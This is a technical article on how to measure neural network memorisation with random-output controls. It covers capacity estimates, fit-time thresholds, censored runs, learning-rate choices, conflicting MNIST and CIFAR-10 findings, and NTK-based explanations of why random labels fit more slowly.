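$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \log_2 V + \log_2 p_i \right).$$

A network scores 0 if it gives every possible output the same probability, $p_i = 1/V$, and the full $n \log_2 V$ if it gives every correct output a probability of 1. If there are 256 possible outputs and the network gives the correct one a probability of 1/2, that example contributes 7 of a possible 8 bits. The experimenter trains the same network on random data sets of increasing size and takes the largest $M$ as an estimate of the network's capacity.

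Other estimates are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), two-layer Transformers were trained on a random mapping from two integers to a third, each between 1 and 512. They memorised 80% of the training examples and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a limit of 2 bits per parameter for facts such as the capital of a country. The small Transformers that Song and Ye trained on random data stored about 0.785 bits per parameter.

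The table applies each estimate to Maltoni and Ferrara's 701,000-parameter network and their control, which requires 12,288 × 8 = 98,304 bits. The last column gives the *capacity fraction*, the number of bits needed to store the training outputs divided by the estimated capacity.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 701,000 parameters | Capacity fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 2,524,000 bits | 3.9% |
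| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | 2.9 | 2,033,000 bits | 4.8% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 1,402,000 bits | 7.0% |
| Song and Ye | 0.785 | 550,000 bits | 17.9% |

Even the lowest estimate puts the network's capacity at more than five times what the control needs, so the random run probably stopped at 87.8% because it ran out of training time rather than capacity. This isn't certain, because none of the estimates comes from a network with the same architecture and training settings. Song and Ye used dropout and strong weight decay, which may have reduced how much their networks could store. They also describe their figure as the amount their networks stored on the data sets they tried, so the architecture may be able to hold more.

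The choice of estimate matters more for smaller networks. A network with 60,000 parameters would hold 216,000 bits at 3.6 bits per parameter but only about 47,000 at 0.785, so it could fully learn the control task under the higher estimate but not the lower one. In that case, the experimenter should measure the network's capacity directly, using the same dropout, weight decay and learning rate as in the real experiment. If the capacity is too small, both tasks need a larger network or a smaller training set.

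Matching the information also matters when the network has capacity to spare. Song and Ye found that the time to fit random data rose roughly exponentially with the capacity fraction, so a control with twice as many bits may take much more than twice as long to fit. A control for multiplication that matched the entropy of the real products could have up to about 13 bits per example, or about 160,000 bits in total. On the lowest estimate, that would raise the capacity fraction from 18% in Maltoni and Ferrara's control to as much as 29%.

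It is best to match $n$ and $V$ separately, not just the total information. A training set of 98,304 examples with one random bit each contains as much information as 12,288 examples with eight bits each, but the network has to distinguish eight times as many inputs. Changing $V$ can also change the size of the network, because many classifiers have a separate output unit for every possible answer, so more answers mean more weights. When Becker and colleagues increased the number of possible random labels, the accuracy of their extra layer first fell, because the labels became harder to guess, and then rose, because the layer had more weights to store them with.

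### A control inside every example

Instead of training a second network, an experimenter can add something random to each output of the real task. So and colleagues did this with sequence alignment, which compares two strings, such as stretches of DNA, by matching up their letters and inserting gaps. Their network read two strings of five letters and wrote a 6 × 6 matrix of scores. The entry $M_{i,j}$ is the best score for aligning the first $i$ letters of one string with the first $j$ letters of the other, and it follows from three neighbouring entries:

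$$M_{i,j} = \max \{ M_{i-1,j-1} + s, \; M_{i-1,j} - 5, \; M_{i,j-1} - 5 \}.$$

Here $s$ is 5 if the two letters at that position match and −4 if they do not, and each gap subtracts 5 points. After the matrix, the network had to write four random bits, which So and colleagues drew once for each example and then kept fixed. The matrix follows a rule, but the network can only get these bits right by memorising them.

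They tracked three accuracies during training: $A_T$ for matrices in the training set, $A_R$ for the random suffixes in the training set and $A_V$ for matrices in the held-out set. The difference

$$G = A_T - A_R$$

measures how far the network is ahead on the matrices. With few training examples, it learned matrices and suffixes at about the same pace, and held-out accuracy stayed low. With more examples, it fitted the matrices before the suffixes, although a matrix has 36 entries and a suffix only four bits.

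When held-out accuracy began to rise, it was close to $G$. To see why this might happen, suppose the network gets 50% of the training matrices and 20% of the suffixes right. If it has also memorised about 20% of the matrices, the rule it has partly learned would account for the remaining 30%, and it should get about 30% of held-out matrices right. For So and colleagues, this match is a sign that the network was learning the rule and memorising examples at the same time.

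The match ends once the network gets nearly all the matrices right. $A_T$ can't rise much further, but $A_R$ keeps increasing as the network memorises more suffixes, so the gap shrinks while held-out accuracy remains high. As So and colleagues also caution, the suffix is only a reference for memorisation. It doesn't measure how hard the matrices themselves would be to memorise, and $G$ doesn't divide the training examples exactly into those the network solved by rule and those it stored. The two accuracies also have different baselines, since a guess gets a four-bit suffix right one time in 16 but almost never gets a whole matrix right.

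The main advantage of this design is that both measurements come from the same network at the same moment, so differences in starting weights or training settings can't explain the gap. The drawback is that the random part may interfere with learning the rule. Huang and colleagues found strong interference when they trained networks on modular addition alongside a randomly labelled subtraction task. To do well on held-out sums, these networks had to be about 1,570 times larger than networks trained on addition alone. The results were similar with 3,000 and 6,000 random examples.

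The networks that wrote suffixes still learned the alignment rule, so the interference was less severe there, though it could have slowed them down. A run without suffixes would show by how much. Becker and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the random labels train only the extra layer. But their method measures how much a network retains about individual examples while it learns the real task, not how long it takes to memorise random outputs.

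### A specification for binary addition

A well-matched control for the binary addition experiment could look like this:

1. **Split:** Treat 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as one pair, which gives 8,256 pairs, and put three quarters of them (6,192) in the training set. Train on both orders, and retrain the network on real addition with the same split.
2. **Outputs:** Shuffle the real sums among the training pairs once, before training, and give both orders of a pair the same sum. This keeps the output frequencies almost exactly.
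3. **Capacity:** The control contains about 47,800 bits, which is between 2% and 9% of the network's capacity on the estimates above. There should be ample room to store it.
4. **Training:** Use the same architecture, learning rate, batch size, dropout and scoring method for both tasks, and the same set of starting weights.
5. **Repetition:** Make at least five independent shuffles, and train a network on each.
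6. **Reshuffled run:** Train one more network with sums that change every epoch, and check that its sequence accuracy stays at or below about 0.8%.
7. **Original control:** Also run the control with independent uniform bits on the same split. The difference between its fit time and that of the matched control shows how much the symmetry and output frequencies contribute together.

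## Measuring and comparing the time to fit

After running the real task and its control, the experimenter has to turn each training curve into a fit time. The choices include what counts as a correct answer, when to score the network and what to do with runs that never reach the threshold. They matter much more for photographs, where the ratio of the two fit times is only about three, than for binary addition.

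### Choosing a threshold and an accuracy measure

Networks tend to fit most random outputs fairly quickly and the last few very slowly, so a control's fit time depends heavily on the threshold. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a network of about 670,000 weights on MNIST after replacing some labels with wrong ones. When 60% of the labels were wrong, the network had memorised half of the wrong labels by epoch 21 and 90% by epoch 50. But no run with wrong labels reached 99.9% accuracy on the whole training set within 200 epochs, whereas runs with the true labels ended at almost 100%. Some later runs with wrong labels and a different training algorithm did reach 99.9%. With that threshold, the main experiment would have given only a lower bound of 200 epochs on the control's fit time.

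Low thresholds avoid this problem, but correct guesses contribute more to the score. With ten equally common classes, a network that has stored 44% of the labels and guesses the rest will score about 50%. At a threshold of 95%, guessing hardly matters, because the network must have stored about 94% of the labels.

The halfway point also depends on the measure. When Baygorrea and Gomes drew every label uniformly at random, the network had memorised half of the incorrect labels by epoch 34, or by epoch 39 after a correction for guessing. They also measured how much information the network's answers carried about the random labels. That measure reached half its maximum at epoch 74, or at epoch 111 when they calculated it from the network's probabilities instead of its top answers.

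With a threshold of 100%, the slowest example alone determines the fit time. A larger training set is more likely to contain a very slow example, so the fit time can rise with the size of the set even if the examples are no harder on average. A threshold of 95% or 99%, chosen in advance, is usually a better compromise. Publishing the whole training curve lets readers apply other thresholds.

For outputs with several tokens, the experimenter also has to choose between token and sequence accuracy. Sequence accuracy is the better basis for a fit time, because a network that has learned only which tokens are common gets few whole outputs right. But sequence accuracy can stay near zero while the network is already learning parts of the outputs, so plotting both measures is worthwhile.

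### When to score the network

Many training programs report a running accuracy, counting the correct answers in each batch before the network updates its weights on that batch. The result averages over all the weights the network had during the epoch, and any dropout is active. The alternative is to stop after each epoch, switch dropout off and score the whole training set. Attri and Guth, and Baygorrea and Gomes, both did this. The running accuracy needs no extra computation, but with dropout it can make random data appear to take several times longer to fit, as Song and Ye found.

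Scoring both tasks the same way doesn't fully solve this, since dropout may disturb stored answers more than computed ones. Dropout also affects training. Arpit and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several regularisers at many strengths, once with true labels and once with random ones. Dropout was the most effective at limiting the fit to random labels without lowering held-out accuracy on the true ones. The ratio will therefore tend to be larger for networks trained with dropout than for those trained without it, even if the experimenter turns dropout off for scoring.

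### Repeated runs and runs that never finish

Fit times vary with the starting weights, the order of the examples and the particular random outputs. A single pair of runs may be enough to establish a twenty-fold difference, but not a 50% difference. Baygorrea and Gomes trained ten networks per condition. In their main experiment, each set of starting weights had its own set of random labels, so the effects of the two could not be separated. They therefore added nine runs that paired each of three sets of starting weights with each of three sets of random labels. The same design would suit a random-output control.

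Runs that stop before reaching the threshold need particular care. Suppose the network takes 40 epochs to reach the threshold on the real task, and five control runs have a budget of 1,000 epochs each. Three reach it, at epochs 600, 800 and 900, and two don't.

- If the experimenter drops the two unfinished runs, the average is 767 epochs and the ratio is 19.
- If the experimenter counts them as 1,000 epochs each, the average is 860 and the ratio is 21.5. This is still too low, because both runs would have needed more than 1,000.
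- The median of all five runs is 900 epochs, for a ratio of 22.5. It is exact, because it would be the same however long the unfinished runs had taken.

Dropping unfinished runs makes the control look faster than it is, because it removes the slowest runs. If the aim is to show that the control is slower than the real task, this error only makes the difference look smaller. It is more serious when someone argues that the control is *not* slower, because the missing runs might have shown a difference. The median is a good default, but it only works if more than half of the runs finish.

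Song and Ye averaged only the finished runs. They report excluding 966 of 1,640 runs when fitting a formula for the time their networks took to memorise random data, and 212 of 3,270 for the corresponding formula on modular division. They had ten runs for each combination of network size and data set, so we can work out that 940 of the 966 came from 94 combinations in which no run finished. Only three combinations on random data had both finished and unfinished runs, and their averages rest on 4 finished runs out of 30. Leaving out the unfinished runs therefore barely changed most of the remaining averages, but it removed the networks that were smallest relative to their data, which are the slowest to memorise. Some were probably too small to store the data at all.

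A higher epoch limit helps to separate slow runs from impossible ones. Song and Ye usually stopped runs at 5,000 epochs. When they allowed six runs up to 30,000 epochs, two finished after 10,416 and 11,724, and the four with slightly smaller networks still didn't finish.

Unfinished runs can also contribute to an estimate directly, through *censored regression*. The experimenter assumes a distribution for the logarithm of the fit time, such as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ is its density and $L$ is the budget, the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that best explain the runs are those that maximise

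$$\sum_{\text{finished}} \log f(\log t_i) \; + \sum_{\text{unfinished}} \log P(\log t > \log L).$$

The method uses the actual time $t_i$ for each finished run and the probability of taking longer than the budget for each unfinished run. Song and Ye used it in a side analysis. The method assumes that every run would eventually finish, which is wrong for a network whose accuracy has levelled off below the threshold.

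### Epochs, updates and presentations

A fit time in epochs is also the number of times the network sees each example, or the number of *presentations* per example. It does not show how often the weights changed. The network makes one *update* for each batch, so with $n$ training examples and batches of size $B$, a run of $T$ epochs makes

$$U = T \times \lceil n/B \rceil$$

updates, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table shows how far the two units can diverge. Its first row has the training set and batch size from the binary addition experiment.

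| Training examples | Batch size | Updates per epoch | Updates in 20 epochs | Epochs needed for 1,920 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 128 | 96 | 1,920 | 20 |
| 12,288 | 1,024 | 12 | 240 | 160 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 24 | 480 | 80 |
| 3,072 | 32 | 96 | 1,920 | 20 |

If a network needed 1,920 updates regardless of batch size and dataset size, its fit time could range from 20 to 160 epochs across these four settings. If it needed to train on each example 20 times, the number of updates would vary instead.

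Real networks fall somewhere in between. For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models to find out how batch size affects the number of updates needed to reach a given error. In every combination of network, data set and training algorithm, larger batches at first reduced the number of updates in proportion. Further increases then saved fewer updates, and eventually none. The number of epochs therefore stays the same while the savings are proportional, but doubles with each doubling of the batch size once the savings stop.

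Measuring fit time in epochs or updates gives the same ratio between a real task and its control if both have equally many examples and the same batch size, because converting epochs to updates multiplies both times by the same number. The unit matters when comparing fit times across data sets of different sizes or experiments with different batch sizes. Batch size itself could still change the ratio if the size beyond which larger batches stop speeding up training differs between the two tasks. Shallue and colleagues found that the data set usually had less influence on that size than the network or the training algorithm did, but none of their data sets was a random-output control.

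### Whether to tune the learning rate for each task

The simplest policy is to give both tasks the same learning rate, because the control is supposed to show how long the same training procedure needs to store the outputs. But researchers usually choose that rate because it works well on the real task. If it suits the control badly, the ratio will be too large for a reason unrelated to rule learning.

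The effect can be considerable. Song and Ye trained networks of two sizes on random data with three learning rates, twice each. These are the average fit times in epochs:

| Learning rate | Larger network (width 216) | Smaller network (width 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 120.5 | 1,507 |
| 0.0003 | 42 | 558 |
| 0.001 | 17 | 814 |

The larger network fit fastest at the highest rate and the smaller one at the middle rate. The choice of rate changed the larger network's fit time by a factor of seven, more than twice the ratio of fit times between random and true labels on photographs.

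Tuning the learning rate separately for the control also has precedent. Shallue and colleagues tuned it for every batch size because the best rate followed no simple rule, and they attribute many disagreements between earlier studies to differences in tuning. However, a control with its own learning rate no longer shows how long the original training procedure would take to memorise the random outputs.

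It seems best to do both. The experimenter can train each task at three or four learning rates and report the ratio at each shared rate, along with the ratio between the fastest real run and the fastest control. If the control is still much slower at its own best rate, the learning rate doesn't explain the difference.

A learning rate that falls during training can also handicap the control. Arpit and colleagues halved the rate every 15 epochs when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 (though not in their measurements of fit time, which used MNIST). A poster on the same research, Krueger, Ballas and colleagues' *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, mentions a suggestion to measure how much a network can effectively fit by multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates. On that measure, training indefinitely with this schedule would be equivalent to only 30 epochs at the initial rate,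 since 15 + 7.5 + 3.75 + … = 30. This would hardly affect a real task that needs 10 epochs at that rate, but a control that needs 35 might never finish.

### Fit times on MNIST in 2017

Arpit and colleagues were early to study how fit time changes with the size of the network and the amount of data. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, at a learning rate of 0.01, and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 100%. For their random data, they replaced some or all of the images with noise that had the same average brightness and spread. They then varied one thing at a time:

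- With 50,000 training examples, they varied the number of units per layer. Wider networks fitted faster, up to a limit. On real images, extra width soon stopped helping, while on noise it went on helping for longer.
- With 4,096 units per layer, they varied the number of examples. Larger training sets took more epochs to fit, and the increase was much steeper for noise than for real images.

They took this as evidence that the networks extract patterns from real data instead of memorising it. Their argument rests on how fit time grows with the size of the training set, not on how much longer noise takes at any one size. Zhang and colleagues had already reported that random labels slow training by a small constant factor, which could have many explanations. For example, noise images might be harder for the first layer to process. But if that were the only difference, and the network memorised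 real images too, doubling the training set should lengthen both fit times by the same proportion.

When the inputs and outputs follow a pattern, the network could mostly work out a new example from the others. An ideal learner that had found the pattern would already give the right answer, so it would need no extra time to fit the new example. When there is no pattern, the network has to store each new example separately.

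This is a better argument than a single ratio, but it isn't conclusive. The handicap from noise images might grow with the number of images. The 100% threshold makes fit time depend on the slowest example, which could matter more for noise. The argument also assumes that storing more examples takes more epochs, which a later experiment has put in doubt.

### Fit times on CIFAR-10 in 2026

Attri and Guth measured fit times on CIFAR-10 with 3,125, 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 training images, each set containing all the images of the smaller ones. They compared true labels, random labels and random pixels, where the images are noise but keep their original labels. Their main network had three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer.

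They also compared two training policies. Under the *fixed* policy, every run used a batch size of 108 and a learning rate of 0.01, so an epoch took 29 updates with the smallest training set and 463 with the largest. Under the *scaled* policy, batch size and learning rate grew with the training set, up to 1,728 and 0.16, so an epoch always took about 29 updates.

If networks stored random outputs one at a time and independently, the number of presentations each example needs shouldn't depend on how many others there are. If the examples competed for space, it should rise. Attri and Guth found that it fell. Under the fixed policy, the epochs needed for 95% training accuracy followed

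$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n},$$

with $a$ about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of $b$ was almost the same for all three, between 72,000 and 78,000. The next table gives the fit times in epochs that follow from the formula with $b$ = 75,000.

| Training images | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels | Ratio of random to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
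| 3,125 | 34.3 | 58.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 |
| 6,250 | 22.3 | 46.7 | 41.4 | 2.1 |
| 12,500 | 16.3 | 40.7 | 35.4 | 2.5 |
| 25,000 | 13.3 | 37.7 | 32.4 | 2.8 |
| 50,000 | 11.8 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 3.1 |

For the same network and task, the ratio nearly doubles from the smallest training set to the largest. Random labels take 70% longer to fit with 3,125 images and three times as long with 50,000. But the difference in epochs is 24.4 at every size, because $b/n$ cancels when we subtract.

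Converting epochs to updates suggests one reason for this. With a batch size of 108, an epoch takes about $n/108$ updates, so the total number of updates is

$$U \approx \frac{n}{108}\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right) = \frac{b}{108} + \frac{a}{108}\,n.$$

The first term is about 700 updates, regardless of the labels or the number of images. The second term adds about 0.10 updates per image with true labels and 0.32 with random ones. On this reading, every run has a start-up phase of about 700 updates, which takes fewer epochs with a larger training set because each epoch contains more updates. As the training set grows, fitting random labels therefore takes fewer epochs but more updates, from about 1,700 with 3,125 images to about 16,800 with 50,000.

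Attri and Guth don't interpret $b$ in this way. They conclude that examples help one another even when their labels have nothing in common, but they don't commit to a mechanism. A common start-up phase would be a rather weak form of such help. The results under the scaled policy don't settle the matter. If the start-up phase always took 700 updates, it would last about 24 epochs at every size under that policy, and the fit time wouldn't fall. The fit time did fall for both true and random labels, but the learning rate was up to 16 times higher, so each update may also have achieved more.

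Under the fixed policy, networks needed far fewer epochs to fit random pixels as the training set grew. Under the scaled policy, networks trained on 12,500 or more of these noise images didn't finish memorising them within the 100-epoch limit. So the choice of batch size and learning rate can determine whether a control finishes within the limit.

In the same study, Attri and Guth varied the network's width and recorded which sizes could fit the training set within 100 epochs. Under the fixed policy, the width needed for random labels grew roughly as $n^{0.4}$, so 16 times as many images required a network about three times as wide. For random pixels the exponent was between 0.5 and 0.7, so the same increase in images required a network four to seven times as wide. These widths depend on both capacity and training speed, because some networks that failed might have succeeded with more epochs.

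These results all come from one run per setting, and each curve has at most five points. Attri and Guth offer the formula only as a summary of their measurements. It can't hold for arbitrarily large training sets, because it implies that a network always needs about 10 passes over correctly labelled images. As they point out, a single pass could be enough if the set were large enough.

### Why the two studies disagree

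Random data took more epochs to fit as the training set grew in experiments from 2017, but fewer in experiments from 2026. The experiments differ in several ways, but none of the differences clearly explains the conflicting results.

The kind of random data doesn't seem to explain the difference. Arpit and colleagues used noise images, while Attri and Guth's main comparison in 2026 used random labels. But they also tested noise images and saw the same decline under the fixed policy. The threshold isn't enough to explain the difference either. The 2017 threshold was 100% and the formula above is for 95%, but Attri and Guth saw fit times fall at 100% as well.

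Fit time rises with the capacity fraction in Song and Ye's experiments, so limited capacity would make larger training sets slower to fit. But it should have had little effect on the 2017 network, which had about 20 million weights at its standard width. Storing 50,000 labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, or around 1% of that network's capacity even on the lowest estimate in the previous section, although the estimate comes from a different kind of network.

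The effect of batch size is harder to assess, because Arpit and colleagues don't mention batch size when they describe their setup. If it was the same for all training sets, the disagreement is partly due to measuring time in epochs rather than updates. Random data would then have needed more updates as the training set grew in both studies. The number of updates would have risen faster than the number of examples in 2017, making the number of epochs rise, but more slowly in 2026, making it fall. This difference in growth rates would remain unexplained.

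The remaining candidates are the type of network, the images and the training algorithm. The 2017 network was fully connected and learned digits, while the 2026 network was convolutional and learned from colour photographs or noise of the same format. Attri and Guth also trained with *momentum*, which carries part of each update over into the next ones. Their momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, according to a formula given by Shallue and colleagues. Arpit and colleagues mention momentum only for their CIFAR-10 networks. But a lower effective rate should lengthen any start-up phase, which would make the number of epochs fall more steeply as the training set grows, rather than rise.

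Both trends could also be real but apply to different ranges. Fit time could fall at first, while the start-up phase dominates, and rise later as the examples begin to interfere with one another. Testing this would require starting from one of the two designs and changing one feature at a time until the trend reversed. That would take little computing time, as all 240 of Attri and Guth's runs on training set size and width took about 11 hours on a single graphics card.

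The studies do agree that random data became slower to fit relative to real data as the training set grew. Arpit and colleagues' argument depends on this relative growth, so the falling epoch counts of 2026 weaken it but don't refute it directly. In the formula above, the ratio rises simply because the start-up phase takes up a smaller share of each run as the training set grows, and this would happen even if every extra image needed as much training as the last.

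Comparing the number of presentations that each extra image adds to the time to fit avoids this problem. By the formula, an extra photograph adds 10.3 presentations with its true label, less than a third of the 34.7 it adds with a random label. For a network that stored every label in the same way, the two numbers should be equal. Estimating them requires at least two sizes of training set, and preferably more, but comparing them gives better evidence of learned patterns than the ratio at any single size.

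### What a report of fit times should contain

To let readers interpret a fit time and compare it with others, the experimenter should state:

1. the threshold, whether it applies to tokens or to whole outputs, and whether the experimenter chose it before seeing the results;
2. whether the score is a running accuracy or comes from a separate pass after each epoch, and whether dropout was on;
3. the number of training examples, the batch size and the number of updates per epoch;
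4. the training algorithm, the learning rate and any schedule, how the experimenter chose them, and the results at other learning rates;
5. the number of random output sets and of starting weights, with the fit time of every run and not only the average;
6. the budget, the number of unfinished runs for each task, their final accuracy and how the average treats them;
7. fit times for both tasks at several sizes of training set, and if possible for more than one size of network.

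In such a report on the binary addition experiment, the entries for other learning rates and other sizes of training set would be blank.

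## Why random outputs take longer to fit, and what networks learn from them

By Attri and Guth's figures, each extra photograph requires more than three times as much additional training if its label is random as it does if its label is true. A mathematical result from 2019 explains how such a difference can arise, at least in very wide networks. It also shows that a network can quickly fit outputs that don't follow the intended rule.

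### How similar inputs speed up or slow down training

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) studied a network with one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Training adjusts only the weights leading into these units. Each step uses the whole training set to reduce the squared difference between the network's outputs and the labels, which are +1 or −1.

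A step that corrects the output for one input also moves the outputs for similar inputs. For $n$ inputs of length 1, an $n \times n$ matrix $H$ describes how strongly each pair is linked:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j \, \big(\pi - \arccos(x_i \cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

The product $x_i \cdot x_j$ is 1 for identical inputs and 0 for inputs at right angles, so $H_{ij}$ is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. If $u(k)$ lists the network's outputs after $k$ steps, $y$ lists the labels and $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step is approximately

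$$u(k+1) = u(k) + \eta H \big(y - u(k)\big).$$

Subtracting both sides from $y$ gives the remaining error:

$$y - u(k+1) = (I - \eta H)\big(y - u(k)\big).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the error by the same matrix. An eigenvector $v_i$ of $H$ is a pattern of errors across the training set that $H$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the scaling factor. Along $v_i$, the error shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda_i$ per step. The outputs start close to zero, so the initial error is $y$ itself, and after $k$ steps

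$$\|y - u(k)\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^{2k} \, (v_i \cdot y)^2.$$

If two images are so similar that $x_1 \cdot x_2 = 0.99$, then $H_{12}$ is about 0.473. The fast eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 0.973, moves both outputs the same way, and the slow one, with an eigenvalue of 0.027, moves them in opposite directions. If the images share a label, all of the error lies along the fast eigenvector. If their labels differ, it all lies along the slow one and shrinks about 36 times more slowly at a small learning rate, because correcting the output for one image undoes part of the correction for the other.

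True labels tend to be the same for similar images, so they lie mostly along fast directions. If a coin flip decides each label instead, $(v_i \cdot y)^2$ is 1 on average for every eigenvector, so random labels are spread evenly across fast and slow directions on average. Arora and colleagues confirmed both patterns on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR. Most directions were slow, because the eigenvalues fell off quickly.

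For example, suppose there are only two directions, and each step removes 50% of the remaining error along the fast one and 1% along the slow one. The table gives the number of steps needed to bring the length of the error below 10% or 1% of its initial value.

| Share of the labels' squared length on the slow direction | Steps to 10% error | Steps to 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| 1% | 6 | 230 |
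| 50% | 195 | 424 |
| All | 230 | 459 |

If the labels lie entirely along the fast direction, the error falls below 1% after 7 steps, since $0.5^7 \approx 0.008$. If they are split equally between the fast and slow directions, the fast part of the error soon becomes negligible, but the slow part, which is $\sqrt{0.5} \times 0.99^k$ after $k$ steps, takes 424 steps to fall below 0.01.

The second row could represent a real task that is nearly all easy, and the third its control. The control takes 33 times as long to reach 10% error but less than twice as long to reach 1%, because by then the remaining error in both tasks is mostly in the slow direction. An accuracy threshold is easier to meet than one on squared error, since an output of 0.3 already counts as correct for a label of +1. Even so, the example shows that a strict threshold can hide a large difference between two tasks.

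Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured the pattern more closely on CIFAR-10 in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, $(v_i \cdot y)^2$ was roughly proportional to $\lambda_i^2$, so a direction with a tenth of another's eigenvalue accounted for about a hundredth as much of the true labels. They derive the exponent of 2 by assuming that labels change only gradually as inputs change, which is not true of random labels.

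### Easy mappings as a rival explanation

In this account, a network can fit outputs quickly without learning the intended rule. Outputs are quick to fit if they vary across the training set in ways that are easy for the network to learn, and a smooth mapping or a few shortcuts can be enough for that.

Suppose every boat in a set of photographs is on blue water and every truck is on a grey road. The total amount of blue in a photograph is a linear function of its pixel values, and Arora and colleagues prove that their network can learn linear functions. The network could therefore separate boats from trucks quickly by measuring blueness. Random labels would be unrelated to both blueness and boats, so the network would take much longer to fit them. As with the letter-counting shortcut in Maltoni and Ferrara's logic data, held-out examples would not reveal that the network was relying on blueness,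 but a photograph of a boat on a trailer might.

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) computed a similarity matrix from an untrained network and labelled each CIFAR-10 image by the sign of its entry in one of the matrix's eigenvectors. The labels were not designed to reflect what the images showed. A ResNet18, a standard image classifier with many layers, fitted the labels in fewer steps and was more accurate on new images when the eigenvector had a larger eigenvalue. Labels from eigenvectors with large eigenvalues follow a learnable function of the pixels, but that function is not the intended rule for recognising objects such as boats or trucks.

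The theory does offer the control some support. Arora and colleagues show that, for their network, the error on new data is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(v_i \cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i}}.$$

The sum is small when the labels lie along fast directions. For the two similar images above, it is about 2 if the labels agree and 73 if they differ. When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of true labels with random ones, the bound and the actual error on new data rose together. So if a network fits a task faster than a control, that is some evidence that it will do well on new data of the same kind, but not that it uses the intended rule. A slow fit is less informative, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error and some rules produce labels that lie along slow directions.

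A second control could test whether an easy mapping is enough to explain a fast fit. For binary addition, an experimenter could give each of the eight output bits its own random weights for the 14 input bits, and set the output bit to 1 when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Choosing thresholds that make each bit 1 as often as it is in the real sums would remove one difference between the tasks. If the network fitted these outputs about as quickly as real sums, its fast fit to real sums would be little evidence that it adds. If it took much longer to fit them, smoothness alone would be a poor explanation for the fast fit to real sums.

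### Where the theory stops

The proof by Arora and colleagues requires a very small learning rate and a hidden layer whose width grows with at least the seventh power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that factor alone is $10^{21}$. Under these conditions, the weights barely move, so the similarities in $H$ stay almost the same throughout training. The network's features (the properties of the input that its hidden units respond to) are therefore practically fixed from the start.

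Ordinary networks change their features during training. The ResNet18 experiment suggests that the theory can still rank tasks by difficulty, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that the similarity matrix rotates, mostly along a single axis. This rotation speeds up fitting and sometimes worsens performance on new data. The theory is therefore a better guide to which task takes longer than to how much longer. The difference in fitting time may be small in some networks. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was "not significantly slower" to fit random labels than true ones.

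The ranking can also fail. Modular addition has a short rule, but the theory for fixed features would class it as hard. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) shows that the task's symmetry makes it fundamentally difficult for networks with fixed features, while networks that move beyond that regime generalise far better. A switch from fixed to changing features could explain such cases, but *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) warns that other training settings can produce the same effects. Marreddy and Liu acknowledge that the field still has no well-established theory of training speed for networks whose features change.

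Observations of the weights suggest what such a theory would have to explain. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares true and random labels in three types of network at a constant learning rate. With true labels, the inner layers had low effective rank, meaning that their weights acted mainly along a few directions. The rank was much higher with random labels. Neighbouring layers also became aligned under true labels, while under random labels this alignment appeared and then disappeared. The two tasks therefore seem to change a network differently, but the early alignment under random labels leaves open the possibility that training on them begins with something other than memorisation.

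### What a network learns about its inputs from random labels

Photographs have structure even when their labels are random. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that a network's first layer picks up some of this structure. The *principal components* of a data set are the directions in which its inputs vary, ordered from most variation to least. For small patches of a photograph, the first is typically overall brightness. When a network is trained on random labels, the weights of its first layer come to vary along the same set of directions.

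The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the initial weights nor the labels favour any direction, so only the inputs can make one direction different from another. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, but Maennel and colleagues found the same alignment in networks trained on real photographs, whether the labels were random or true.

To see whether this learning is useful, Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. The second stage went faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were true or random. Because the first stage could have sped up the second just by enlarging the weights, which can act like a change in learning rate, they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage, and the advantage remained.

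They then reproduced the benefit without training on random labels, by calculating starting weights for three layers from the statistics of the images. After 1,000 updates on true labels, a small network with these weights had a training accuracy of 68%, compared with 58% for ordinary starting weights. Its accuracy on new images was 56%, compared with 53%.

With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, pre-training on random labels slowed down later training. Many units in the later layers had become so specialised that they hardly responded to new images, which left the network with less usable capacity. This effect was weaker in wider networks. Across a large set of experiments, pre-training on random labels often sped up later training and rarely slowed it down.

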